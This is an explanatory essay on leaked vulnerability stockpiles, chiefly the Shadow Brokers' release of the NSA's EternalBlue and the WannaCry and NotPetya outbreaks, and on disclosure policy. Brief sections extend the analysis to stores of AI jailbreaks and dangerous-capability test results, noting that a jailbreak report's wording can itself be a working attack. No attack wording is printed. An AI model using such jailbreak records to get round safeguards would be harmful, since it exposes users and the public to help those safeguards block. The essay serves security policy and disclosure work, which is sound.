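# Leaks of exploit and vulnerability stockpiles, and what they imply for a store of AI jailbreaks and dangerous-capability results

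## Why organisations keep records of unfixed flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files or taking control of a machine. Repairing one can take months, and in the meantime someone has to record what the flaw is and where it is. Software companies keep such records to organise their repairs, and disclosure bodies keep them to warn the right companies. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, keep records of flaws they want left unrepaired, so that they can use them to get into other people's computers.

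Several of these collections have leaked. In 2012 attack code leaked from a programme through which Microsoft warns security firms of coming fixes, and in 2013 intruders broke into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed bugs. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2016, and in 2017 WikiLeaks published material on the CIA's tools under the name Vault 7. AI developers and the researchers who test their models now hold similar records of ways around a model's safeguards and of how much a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The software leaks are the nearest precedent for what a theft of those records might do.

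### One flaw from discovery to repair

wolfSSL is an open-source library that handles encryption on billions of devices. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic uses to search for vulnerabilities, found a flaw in it that would let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, the model also built an exploit, meaning working code that makes use of a vulnerability. A finder can stop earlier, at a proof of concept: minimal code that shows the flaw is real, often well short of a full attack.

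The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of flaws and coordinated their repair since 1988. Its introductory guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the handling of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

When a flaw is first discovered, only the finder knows about it. The finder's notes are most valuable to an attacker at this point, because nobody is working on a fix and defenders don't know what to look for. Specialists call a flaw that has no fix a zero-day. Google's threat-intelligence staff use the term more narrowly, for flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 of these for 2025.

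The finder then reports the flaw to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The vendor's staff check the report, rank it against others and queue it. Two organisations now hold a full description of the flaw, and an attacker can steal either copy. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors met that deadline for 1,629 of 1,927 flaws and needed up to two more weeks for another 238.

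A patch removes a flaw from the machines that install it, but its release also reveals much of what was secret about the flaw. Attackers study patches to work out what they repair, so Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw. A thief who holds the original report still saves some work, but others can now find out about the flaw without it.

Even after a fix is released, a flaw stays open on every machine whose owner has not installed the update. Companies that build a library such as wolfSSL into their products must adopt the new version and ship it before owners can install it, a delay that Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls the "upstream patch gap". Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that some 13,000 organisations studied by the telecoms company Verizon took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year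 before. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. An old record of a flaw can therefore still do damage. By Russo's account, WannaCry, the ransomware worm of May 2017, spread through machines that lacked a patch Microsoft had released that March.

Attackers often exploit a vulnerability before a patch is available. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch was released. In 2018 the figure was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only the flaws that attackers did exploit, and a typical backlog may contain many that nobody ever will. Still, they suggest that much of the danger falls in the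 weeks when the flaw exists only in private records.

### Disclosure and embargo

People who found flaws used to either negotiate privately with the vendor, which might do nothing, or publish everything at once, sometimes without telling the vendor. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure as the compromise that grew out of these problems and is now standard practice. The finder tells the vendor first, often through an intermediary, and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. This period of agreed secrecy is called the embargo.

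Organisations disagree about how long a flaw should stay private. For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers had let vendors set the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team now imposes a deadline. CERT/CC is stricter. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Anthropic has worked to a 90-day deadline. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets 30 days for the serious ones and 45 for the rest. In most cases the fix arrives in time. Of 312 flaws in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), 268 had a fix before public disclosure and 19 got one only afterwards.

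A longer embargo gives engineers more time to fix a flaw, but it also gives outsiders more time to find it independently, which specialists call rediscovery. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners make this point in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), and add that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, even by accident.

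CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* gives the arithmetic behind that warning. Suppose each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of parties, which is about 99% with 10 parties, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. When flaws came to light in 2021 in Log4j, a component of many products, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors. On the same assumption, a secret shared with that many vendors would hold about 19% of the time. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, because the true rate is hard to measure, and leaks through a shared contractor or mailing list would not be independent. Project Zero refuses requests from affected organisations for early copies by default, because it has seen such sharing raise the risk of leaks and slow the release of patches.

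### Who holds the records, and for what

An agency that breaks into computers keeps exploits to use them. These work only while the flaws stay unfixed, so the agency has a reason to keep the flaws secret, and no disclosure deadline limits how long the stockpile remains dangerous. Private firms that hold exploits have the same reason for secrecy and no disclosure deadline either. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of 2025's zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups.

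A vendor tracks bugs in its own products so that its engineers can fix them. Each entry should lose its value within months, but the tracker never empties because new reports keep arriving. It may also sit on the same network as the source code, so an intruder could steal both the recorded flaws and the code in which to find more. In a 2025 campaign that Charrier and colleagues link to Chinese espionage, intruders went after technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and development documents that they could search for further flaws.

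An intermediary such as CISA collects reports about many companies' products and passes them on. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA checks each report against those it already has and catalogues everything known at that point. Such a catalogue may hold less about any one product than the vendor's own tracker, but it covers products from across the industry.

Finders who report flaws in bulk also accumulate records of unfixed ones. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. In May the counts were 1,596 and 97, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. The number without a known patch had roughly tripled in under six months, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these are probably false alarms, because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 reports without an outside check.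 But the count also omits many flaws that the company and its partners have confirmed and lack the capacity to report. Such stores grow, even if nobody intends to build one, because machines now find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them.

One organisation can have more than one of these purposes. The NSA, whose tools the Shadow Brokers published, also co-wrote the July 2026 guidance on working with outside researchers (NSA, 2026). A researcher might reasonably worry that a flaw reported to one part of a government will end up in another part's stockpile. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, but CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* exempts flaws that outsiders report to CISA for coordination.

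### What a thief would find in a record

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields in one of the company's records of a flaw, including the project, the version and location of the faulty code, the class of bug, severity ratings, a description, technical details, steps to reproduce the fault and a digital fingerprint of the proof of concept. Before the maintainer hears of the flaw, the public sees only a date and a fingerprint of the whole record, which anyone can later use to check the published details. Project Zero discloses slightly more, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of a report. Willis argues that this is not a blueprint for attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws.

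Each further item shortens a thief's work:

| Content of the record | What a thief gains | What the thief still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Product name and date of report | A hint about where to look | Find the flaw |
| Description and location | The flaw itself | Trigger it and build an attack |
| Proof of concept with steps to reproduce | Code that triggers the flaw | Turn it into a reliable attack |
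| Working exploit | A usable attack | Choose targets and reach them |
| List of affected products | A choice of targets, though no way in by itself | Combine it with any of the above |

If a vendor's or an intermediary's files leaked, the harm would depend largely on how much work it takes to turn a proof of concept into a working exploit. Google Project Zero thinks it takes a lot, because a modern attack usually needs several flaws chained together and its reports typically cover only one. Anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have managed without the report, so on this view publishing a handful of unfixed flaws barely helps attackers.

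That reasoning is sound for a handful of flaws, but it applies poorly to the theft of a whole store, where a thief may find several flaws that belong to the same exploit chain. It has also become dated, because Project Zero last revised the text in July 2025 and Mythos Preview has since built the wolfSSL exploit itself. Anyone with access to a model of that strength now needs much less skilled human labour to turn a bug report into an attack.

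### The AI counterparts

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes an AI model give help its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. A jailbreak report might state that a model answered nine of ten test questions it should have declined, and include the wording the tester used. That wording may be the whole attack, which would make the report itself a working exploit. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know of it, and calls for an intermediary modelled on CERT/CC to receive such reports.

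A dangerous-capability result is a test record of how much a model can help with serious harm. It might state that a model with its safeguards switched off completed 14 of 20 stages of a simulated break-in, and include the transcripts. The score alone would be of little use to a criminal, but the transcripts might be very useful. Both sorts of record can be information hazards, the term for risks that arise from the spread of true information.

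### The work of running a store

Anyone who runs a software or AI store of this kind has to estimate how much harm a leak would do. That depends on how many entries have no fix, how much each one contains and how many people use the affected products. The operator should use the estimate to decide whether an entry needs a working exploit or only a description, and whether to keep the exploit once it has served its purpose.

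The first step in guarding the store is to limit who can read it. CERT/CC's *Operational Security* advises sharing a report with the fewest people who can get the flaw fixed. It also recommends considering separate infrastructure, because the systems that track flaws also have flaws. CERT/CC has seen image files in incoming reports cause problems in the email and ticketing systems that received them.

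The need to share reports limits how tightly they can be restricted. Under the strictest of the usual confidentiality labels, an analyst who receives a report may be unable to show it to the colleagues who would write the fix, so CERT/CC recommends a less strict label for most cases.

Some stores will still leak. CERT/CC tells those responding to a leak to ask what got out, how it got out and what they will do about it. An operator can answer the first question only if, before the leak, it kept a reliable list of what the store held and a log of who opened it.

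## Estimating what a leak can cost: the Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for taking control of computers running Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years before outsiders obtained a copy and published it. In 2017 it helped spread WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging computer attacks on record. The dates of the main events are public, and auditors, health researchers and economists have measured parts of the damage. This record gives a starting point for estimating how much damage a stockpile leak can do.

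### From the first posting to the outbreaks

On 13 August 2016, a new Twitter account in the name of the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of NSA hacking tools and posted a free sample. *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a New York Times investigation from November 2017 reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reported that it was clear at once that the tools were genuine. Fortune (2016) reported that the sample worked against network equipment from makers such as Cisco and Fortinet. According to Russo, the auction drew little interest from the governments and companies the group most wanted to attract.

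On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers put a set of Windows tools up for sale and published lists of the tools' names. emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017), a post on a national-security blog, matched those lists, including the version numbers, to the files released in April. Microsoft released MS17-010, the patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue, on 14 March. On 14 April the group published EternalBlue and other Windows tools.

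WannaCry appeared four weeks later. It was ransomware, which locked a computer's files and demanded payment to release them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that made it a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next without anyone's help. NotPetya, which struck on 27 June, also looked like ransomware, but its makers wanted to paralyse Ukrainian networks and had not designed it to keep track of the codes that would unlock a victim's files. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) attributes NotPetya to Russian military intelligence.

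| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | First posting and sample | – |
| 8 January 2017 | The group names its Windows tools | 148 |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases MS17-010 | 65 |
| 14 April 2017 | The group publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 28 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 46 |

The April release caused alarm. *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) quoted one specialist who saw several dozen exploits in it, including zero-days, and a blog that half-seriously advised people to switch off their Windows computers for a few days. That night, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) gave a less alarming count. Of the twelve exploits it named, five relied on flaws fixed in 2014 or earlier, and four on flaws fixed a month before by MS17-010. The other three worked only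 on products Microsoft no longer supported. By that account, four of the twelve would have worked against a fully updated computer on 13 March, and none would have on 14 April. Most of the twelve were already out of date and WannaCry needed only one, so the number of entries in a stockpile is a poor guide to how much harm its loss will do.

### What each party could have done in time

For the first 148 days, hardly anyone outside the NSA had reason to think that a Windows tool kit was missing. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a May 2017 Washington Post story, cites a former senior official as saying that after the August posting, officials judged that the leak had already reduced the tools' intelligence value and decided that the NSA would alert the affected vendors. The story doesn't give a date for the warning to Microsoft or for the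 agency's discovery that EternalBlue was among the losses. If the NSA had assumed on 13 August that all its kits had been stolen and reported every flaw in them, a vendor working to Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have released a patch by 11 November, six months before WannaCry.

The January list left much less room for doubt. emptywheel argued that an agency that learns from such a list what a hostile group plans to release should warn the affected companies. Microsoft then cancelled a patch day for the first time, in February, citing an unspecified last-minute problem. MS17-010, released in March, credited nobody with reporting the flaws. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* reports that outsiders took the timing and the missing credit as signs that the NSA had tipped the company off. Microsoft would neither confirm nor deny it.

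Microsoft was probably warned about the flaw before the material was released on 14 April, though the evidence consists of unnamed officials' accounts and suggestive dates. Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017) reports Microsoft's statement that day that only reporters had contacted it about the released material. This doesn't rule out an earlier warning about the flaw itself, because the material had only just come out.

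The patch gave everyone else their first chance to act, 31 days before the exploit became public. Little in the announcements suggested that the patch was urgent. Microsoft (2017) listed MS17-010 as one entry among many in its monthly summary. The security firm Trend Micro highlighted a different bulletin and mentioned this one as "also included". Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA had done its part by informing Microsoft, but that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was.

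A loud alarm in March would also have helped attackers, by telling them which patch to reverse-engineer a month before the Shadow Brokers released a finished exploit. England did have a quieter alarm. NHS Digital, an IT body for the National Health Service, sent an alert on 17 March asking hospital trusts to install the patch, and another on 28 April. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, found that the health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts complied. Eight weeks after the first alert, at least 34 trusts still had machines that WannaCry could lock. A warning from a minister or an intelligence chief might have got more attention than an emailed alert, but the English experience suggests that someone would still have had to chase the organisations that did nothing.

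From 14 April attackers could build on a public exploit, and owners of vulnerable computers had 28 days before WannaCry to install a patch that already existed. The US government now warned the public. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert dated 15 April, called the tools a possible critical threat and directed readers to Microsoft's list of fixes. Microsoft could also have issued a patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, before the outbreak rather than immediately after it. An earlier release would have made little difference to the NHS, where most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March.

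Owners had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry. That is longer than the 43-day median for fully patching a flaw in Verizon's 2026 figures, but a worm spreads through the machines whose owners patch last or never. Millions of operating systems still lacked proper updates after WannaCry, according to a Columbia SIPA case study (2022), and NotPetya followed 46 days later.

### The charge of hoarding

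Two days into the outbreak, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly criticized government stockpiles in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. He wrote that exploits in government hands had leaked repeatedly, and he compared the loss of EternalBlue to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international rule requiring governments to report flaws to vendors and forbidding them to stockpile, sell or exploit them. Smith was not neutral, since his company had written the flawed code, but he accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility and added that customers who leave computers unpatched have some too.

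Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, defended the agency, telling the Post that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". A former employee called the intelligence that EternalBlue had brought in "unreal". The NSA's defenders also pointed out that the agency had warned Microsoft, which issued a patch before the exploit was leaked. At a White House briefing in December 2017, a reporter asked how far the NSA was to blame for WannaCry. Thomas Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, answered "not at all", but conceded that the government needed to protect its tools better.

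The order of events shows where the missile comparison fails. The NSA could make a stolen exploit much less powerful by telling Microsoft about the flaw, but an army cannot disarm a stolen missile.

But the agency gave that warning only after the theft, and it had time to do so because the thieves published in stages. They named the Windows tools 96 days before releasing them. If they had released everything on 13 August 2016, owners of Windows computers would have had no patch to install. Critics in the Post's story asked what would have happened if the tools had been released in 2014, before the US government had begun upgrading its own vulnerable machines. emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”* treats this as a real possibility, because the Shadow Brokers said their Windows files came from a 2013 tool kit. Someone may have held a working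 EternalBlue for years while the Pentagon was still exposed to it. A stockpile's owner who plans to warn vendors after discovering a theft is relying on the thief to delay publication.

### What WannaCry did

Even the number of infected computers is uncertain. The National Audit Office reports more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries, while MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) reports more than 300,000 in 150 countries.

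The English health service offers the closest look at what such infections did. WannaCry affected at least 80 of its 236 trusts. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution when no central advice arrived in time. Counting only infected trusts would therefore have missed more than half of those affected. The attack also infected 603 other organisations, including 595 general practices. The auditors worked from the organisations' own reports and an analysis of internet activity, and they revised the numbers slightly as they checked them. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, written when the report first came out, gives 81 affected trusts.

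NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments in the week from 12 May. That count left out repeat outpatient visits, so officials used the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. Nearly two thirds of this commonly quoted total is therefore extrapolation. The total excludes appointments with general practitioners, which nobody counted. At least 139 patients lost an appointment after an urgent referral for possible cancer, and five hospitals diverted emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients.

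*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records from the attack with a baseline and found no significant difference in total activity across all trusts. At the infected hospitals, however, admissions fell by about 6% a day. The national total can hide serious local disruption because the infected hospitals were a minority and others could take some of their patients. Counting cancellations can also exaggerate how much care patients lost for good, since hospitals can rebook.

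Estimates of the cost in money are much rougher. Columbia SIPA puts the losses from WannaCry at about $4 billion. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) quotes an article in which Bossert wrote only that it "cost billions". Spread over 200,000 to 300,000 computers, $4 billion is about $13,000 to $20,000 each. That is far more than a computer costs to replace, so the estimate must consist mostly of lost business and staff time, which are hard to measure. Even the NHS, one of the most closely studied victims, had not added up its own costs when the auditors reported. A total of a few billion dollars is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

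The ransom the attackers collected does not show how much damage they did. No NHS organisation paid, and Bossert thought the attackers had raised little money because word spread that paying did not unlock anything.

WannaCry was also stopped early. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a kill-switch in the program, and it no longer locked the machines it reached. Of the 34 trusts it locked out, 29 were in two regions of England, which NHS England believes is because it reached those regions earlier in the day. Another 21 trusts later showed signs of contact with the worm, though for some the cause may have been their own security checks. Without the kill-switch, the number of locked-out trusts could have been up to 60% higher in England alone. Bossert credited good preparation for the light damage in the United States, but admitted that "to some degree, we got lucky".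 An estimate of the harm a leak can do should therefore allow for outcomes worse than WannaCry.

### NotPetya's cost, direct and indirect

Losses from NotPetya are better documented because it hit large listed companies, which have to tell investors about serious losses. Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles, and identified eight such firms outside Ukraine and Russia with enough data to study. The firms' reported costs ranged from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck, and totaled about $1.8 billion.

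The researchers then used a database of almost a million trading relationships to find the eight firms' customers, and conservatively estimated that those customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct loss. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The published version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), reports the same fourfold ratio. The ratio comes from one attack on a handful of very large suppliers, so it may not apply to other cases, but it suggests that victims' own reports can miss most of the cost.

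Those reports are uncertain too. The Council on Foreign Relations relayed an early total of $1.2 billion, when Merck had reported $300 million for one quarter and expected about the same for the next. The Times investigation puts FedEx's loss at $300 million, while Crosignani and colleagues put it at $400 million. They also list $43 million for the skincare company Beiersdorf, which is close to the value of the €35 million in sales that the firm said were delayed until the following quarter, so their list may count some postponed income as lost.

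Direct and indirect losses total $9.1 billion, close to the $10 billion people often quote for NotPetya. The match is weak evidence for the $10 billion figure, because the study left out private companies, hospitals, government agencies, and firms in Ukraine, the country the attack hit hardest.

It is also unclear how much of this loss was due to the leak. NotPetya got into companies through tampered accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for their tax reports. It then spread using EternalBlue and Mimikatz, a tool already in circulation that finds passwords on an infected machine. Those passwords let it spread to computers that had been patched against EternalBlue. Without EternalBlue, the attackers would still have had a way in and might still have done great damage, though probably more slowly or to fewer machines. The loss estimates do not separate the damage due to each tool, so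 it would be wrong to attribute the whole sum to the NSA's stockpile.

The leak also hurt the agency itself. The Times reported in November 2017 that the NSA was still replacing much of its arsenal, had cut back on new operations and was losing experienced staff. Investigators questioned employees under polygraph and suspended some of them. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, said that after such a leak "you essentially have to start over". An NSA spokesman denied that morale had suffered. The dollar figures don't include these losses, which a stockpile's owner would bear even if every machine in the world had the patch.

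### How the tools got out, and who had them earlier

Fifteen months after the Shadow Brokers' first posting, investigators did not know whether an outsider had broken in, an insider had taken the files, or both. The group had complete tool kits, which an insider could have carried out on a thumb drive. It also had unrelated files that someone seems to have taken at different times. Some of these were slide presentations, which makes it unlikely that the group had just found tools that careless NSA hackers left on an outside computer. None of the files were from later than 2013.

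US officials strongly believed that the operation was Russian, but they had brought no charges over the leak itself. Suspicion fell for a time on Harold Martin, a contractor whom the FBI arrested in 2016 with a huge hoard of secret material at home. His collection included much of what the Shadow Brokers published. Officials did not think he had supplied it deliberately, but they examined whether someone had stolen it from him. Schneier on Security's *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?* (2017) called him the simplest explanation, but noted that the documents suggested someone with a different sort of access. The same post raised the possibility that the source was a separate loss of hacking tools, which officials had discovered in the summer of 2015. In one known case from that year, Russian hackers stole NSA tools from the home computer of an employee who had taken them home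 from work.

A former employee told the Times that the agency did not know how to stop the releases, "or even what 'it' is". An agency that does not know which files it has lost cannot tell vendors which flaws to fix first, unless it reports them all.

At least one other group had some of this capability before the Shadow Brokers appeared. In 2019 Symantec's *Buckeye* traced a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool that gives an intruder continuing access to a machine, to attacks on 31 March 2016 by an espionage group also called Buckeye. That was more than four months before the Shadow Brokers' first posting and more than a year before they released the Windows tools. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) describes the group as linked to China. The group installed the tool using two then-unpatched flaws. Microsoft fixed one of them in March 2017, and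 other exploits in the Shadow Brokers' release also used it.

Buckeye's variants differed from the published ones and seemed to be newer, so they probably did not come from the same leak. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it had captured, perhaps during an NSA attack. It finds less support for the idea that Buckeye got them from a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, treats how Buckeye got the tools as unknown.

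If Symantec's suggestion is right, the exploit could be obtained without stealing it from the stockpile, because each use gives the target a chance to copy it. Either way, at least one of the NSA's flaws was no longer secret a year before the agency's warning led to a patch. Independent rediscovery would also end a flaw's secrecy. The value of keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else having it, and the NSA may not have known that somebody did.

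### Which causes had to be present

The NSA kept the flaw secret, someone took the exploit, the Shadow Brokers published it, attackers chose to build a worm with it, and many computer owners had not installed the patch. If any one of these had been missing, WannaCry would not have happened as it did, though some would have been easier to replace than others.

If the NSA had reported the flaw when the agency first used it, the patch would have been about five years old by May 2017, and Windows XP, which Microsoft still supported then, could have received it too. WannaCry's makers could choose any exploit in the April release, including those for flaws fixed years earlier, and they used one whose patch was two months old. This suggests that an early report would have prevented most of the damage. Still, the agency held the flaw for years without a known mass attack, so secrecy alone did not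 cause the outbreak.

The theft mattered because it led to publication. Buckeye also had NSA-derived tools, however it got them, and Symantec found it using them against a few targets, including in Hong Kong and Belgium, apparently to steal information. Those attacks were serious for the victims but did far less harm than locking 200,000 computers. Publication made working code available to every criminal and government at once, and the Post reported that even a novice could now do damage with it.

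A capable attacker may not have needed the leak. The United States blames WannaCry on North Korea, and a state's programmers might have rebuilt the exploit themselves by studying the March patch. A reporter asked Bossert, in effect, whether the attackers would have managed without the leak. He gave no clear answer, but said they had assembled their tool from several sources and had not created all of it. The leak probably saved the attackers time during weeks when many machines had no patch.

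In EternalBlue's early days, the NSA's own hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. WannaCry's makers chose to build the exploit into a worm that spread without selected targets, and that choice accounts for much of the difference in scale. As Bossert argued, they bear the primary moral blame for the harm to hospitals. But a stockpile's owner cannot control what a thief's eventual customers or readers will do, so an estimate of the possible damage has to allow for the most reckless of them.

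WannaCry depended on unpatched machines. All the NHS organisations it infected were running Windows systems that were unpatched or no longer supported. The auditors add that properly managed firewalls would have protected them anyway, so each organisation had a second defence available that did not depend on the NSA or Microsoft. Patching mattered less for NotPetya, because one unpatched computer could expose the passwords to many patched ones, so an organisation that had updated 99% of its machines could still lose nearly all of them.

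Owners were slow to close these gaps. Two years after WannaCry, more than a million machines visible from the internet were still running the outdated Windows component that EternalBlue targeted, according to *Ransomware*, a paper on attacks against Windows networks. Many of these machines may have been patched. The NHS still had about 2,300 computers running Windows XP.

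## Deciding what to keep unfixed, and for how long

Anyone who finds a flaw can report it or keep it secret. A report usually leads to a patch, which protects the product's users and eventually makes the flaw useless to the finder. Keeping the flaw secret, as the NSA did with the one behind EternalBlue, preserves a way into other people's computers but leaves the finder's own country or customers exposed to anyone else who discovers the flaw.

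Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on who else knows about the flaw. In Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, Lillian Ablon of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives the case for secrecy when a rival state doesn't know about a flaw. Publishing it would let the rival protect its own machines while holding other secret flaws in reserve. If the rival already has the flaw, a patch would take away its way in. The holder usually can't tell whether a rival knows, so it has to estimate how often outsiders rediscover flaws.

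### The US review process

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep unfixed. Its public charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. By default, agencies tell the vendor about a flaw, unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

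An agency that learns of such a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which circulates it to the other agencies. The Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, then decides. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They look for consensus and vote if they can't reach it, and an agency that disagrees can contest the result. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should hear about the flaw within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it must reconsider the flaw every year.

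The board weighs the flaw's danger to defenders against its value for operations, and considers relations with companies and foreign partners. Members ask how widely people use the product and how likely hostile actors are to discover the flaw. They also ask whether enough owners would install a patch to outweigh the help the patch would give attackers who study it. The slow patching before WannaCry shows that too few owners may install one in time.

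The charter's main exception covers flaws that the government can't freely disclose because of a partner agreement or a sensitive operation. An agency with such a flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair, under rules in a classified annex. An agency that buys an exploit under a contract forbidding disclosure may therefore be able to keep the flaw out of the ordinary vote, and outsiders can't check how often this happens.

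Rob Joyce, the White House official who released the charter, defended keeping some flaws unfixed. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors" whose activities might otherwise go unnoticed. Joyce had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit, so he knew how useful such flaws could be and also had a stake in keeping them.

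New America's Open Technology Institute, a think-tank programme that had campaigned for reform, welcomed the release of rules for what it called a "highly secretive process" (*OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*, 2017). The charter made the criteria public, but outsiders can't see how the board applies them to any particular flaw, so they can't judge whether its estimates of rediscovery are any good.

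### Two studies of rediscovery

RAND's researchers had rare access to a private collection of zero-days. *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (Federal Times, 2017) describes it as more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, of the sort a government might want to keep. About 40% were still not public when the researchers checked, and the average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. Turning a flaw into a working exploit took a median of only 22 days.

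A quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Technology Decisions reports that no characteristic of a flaw indicated how long it would last. An agency therefore can't choose to keep only the long-lived flaws and report the others.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) also estimated the collision rate, which is the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. The estimate was about 5.7% a year.

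The 5.7% annual rate is hard to reconcile with the lifetimes. At that rate, only about 8% of a stockpile would be public after 18 months, yet 25% of RAND's flaws were. The definitions may explain part of the gap, because any publication ends a flaw's secrecy, while only an independent find counts as a collision. The lifetimes are probably the better guide for an agency that wants to know how long an exploit will last, and they are less reassuring.

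For *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead studied flaws that people had reported. They searched the records of the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL for flaws that two different parties had reported. The first version, in July 2017, used more than 4,000 flaws and concluded that outsiders rediscovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. Many people still quote those numbers, but a revision that October changed them.

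The mistake was in the Chrome data, where the researchers had relied on duplicate labels in Google's bug database. Many of the duplicate reports came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting a bug twice, so they were not rediscoveries. After checking the records by hand, the researchers counted about 2,600 flaws and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures are shares of the flaws in each set of records, and treating them as yearly rates requires a further assumption.

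In the July version, Herr and colleagues also estimated that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The revision dropped this thought experiment about intelligence agencies' flaws, so the estimate is no longer good evidence against stockpiling.

Even after the correction, the two studies point in different directions, and there are several likely reasons:

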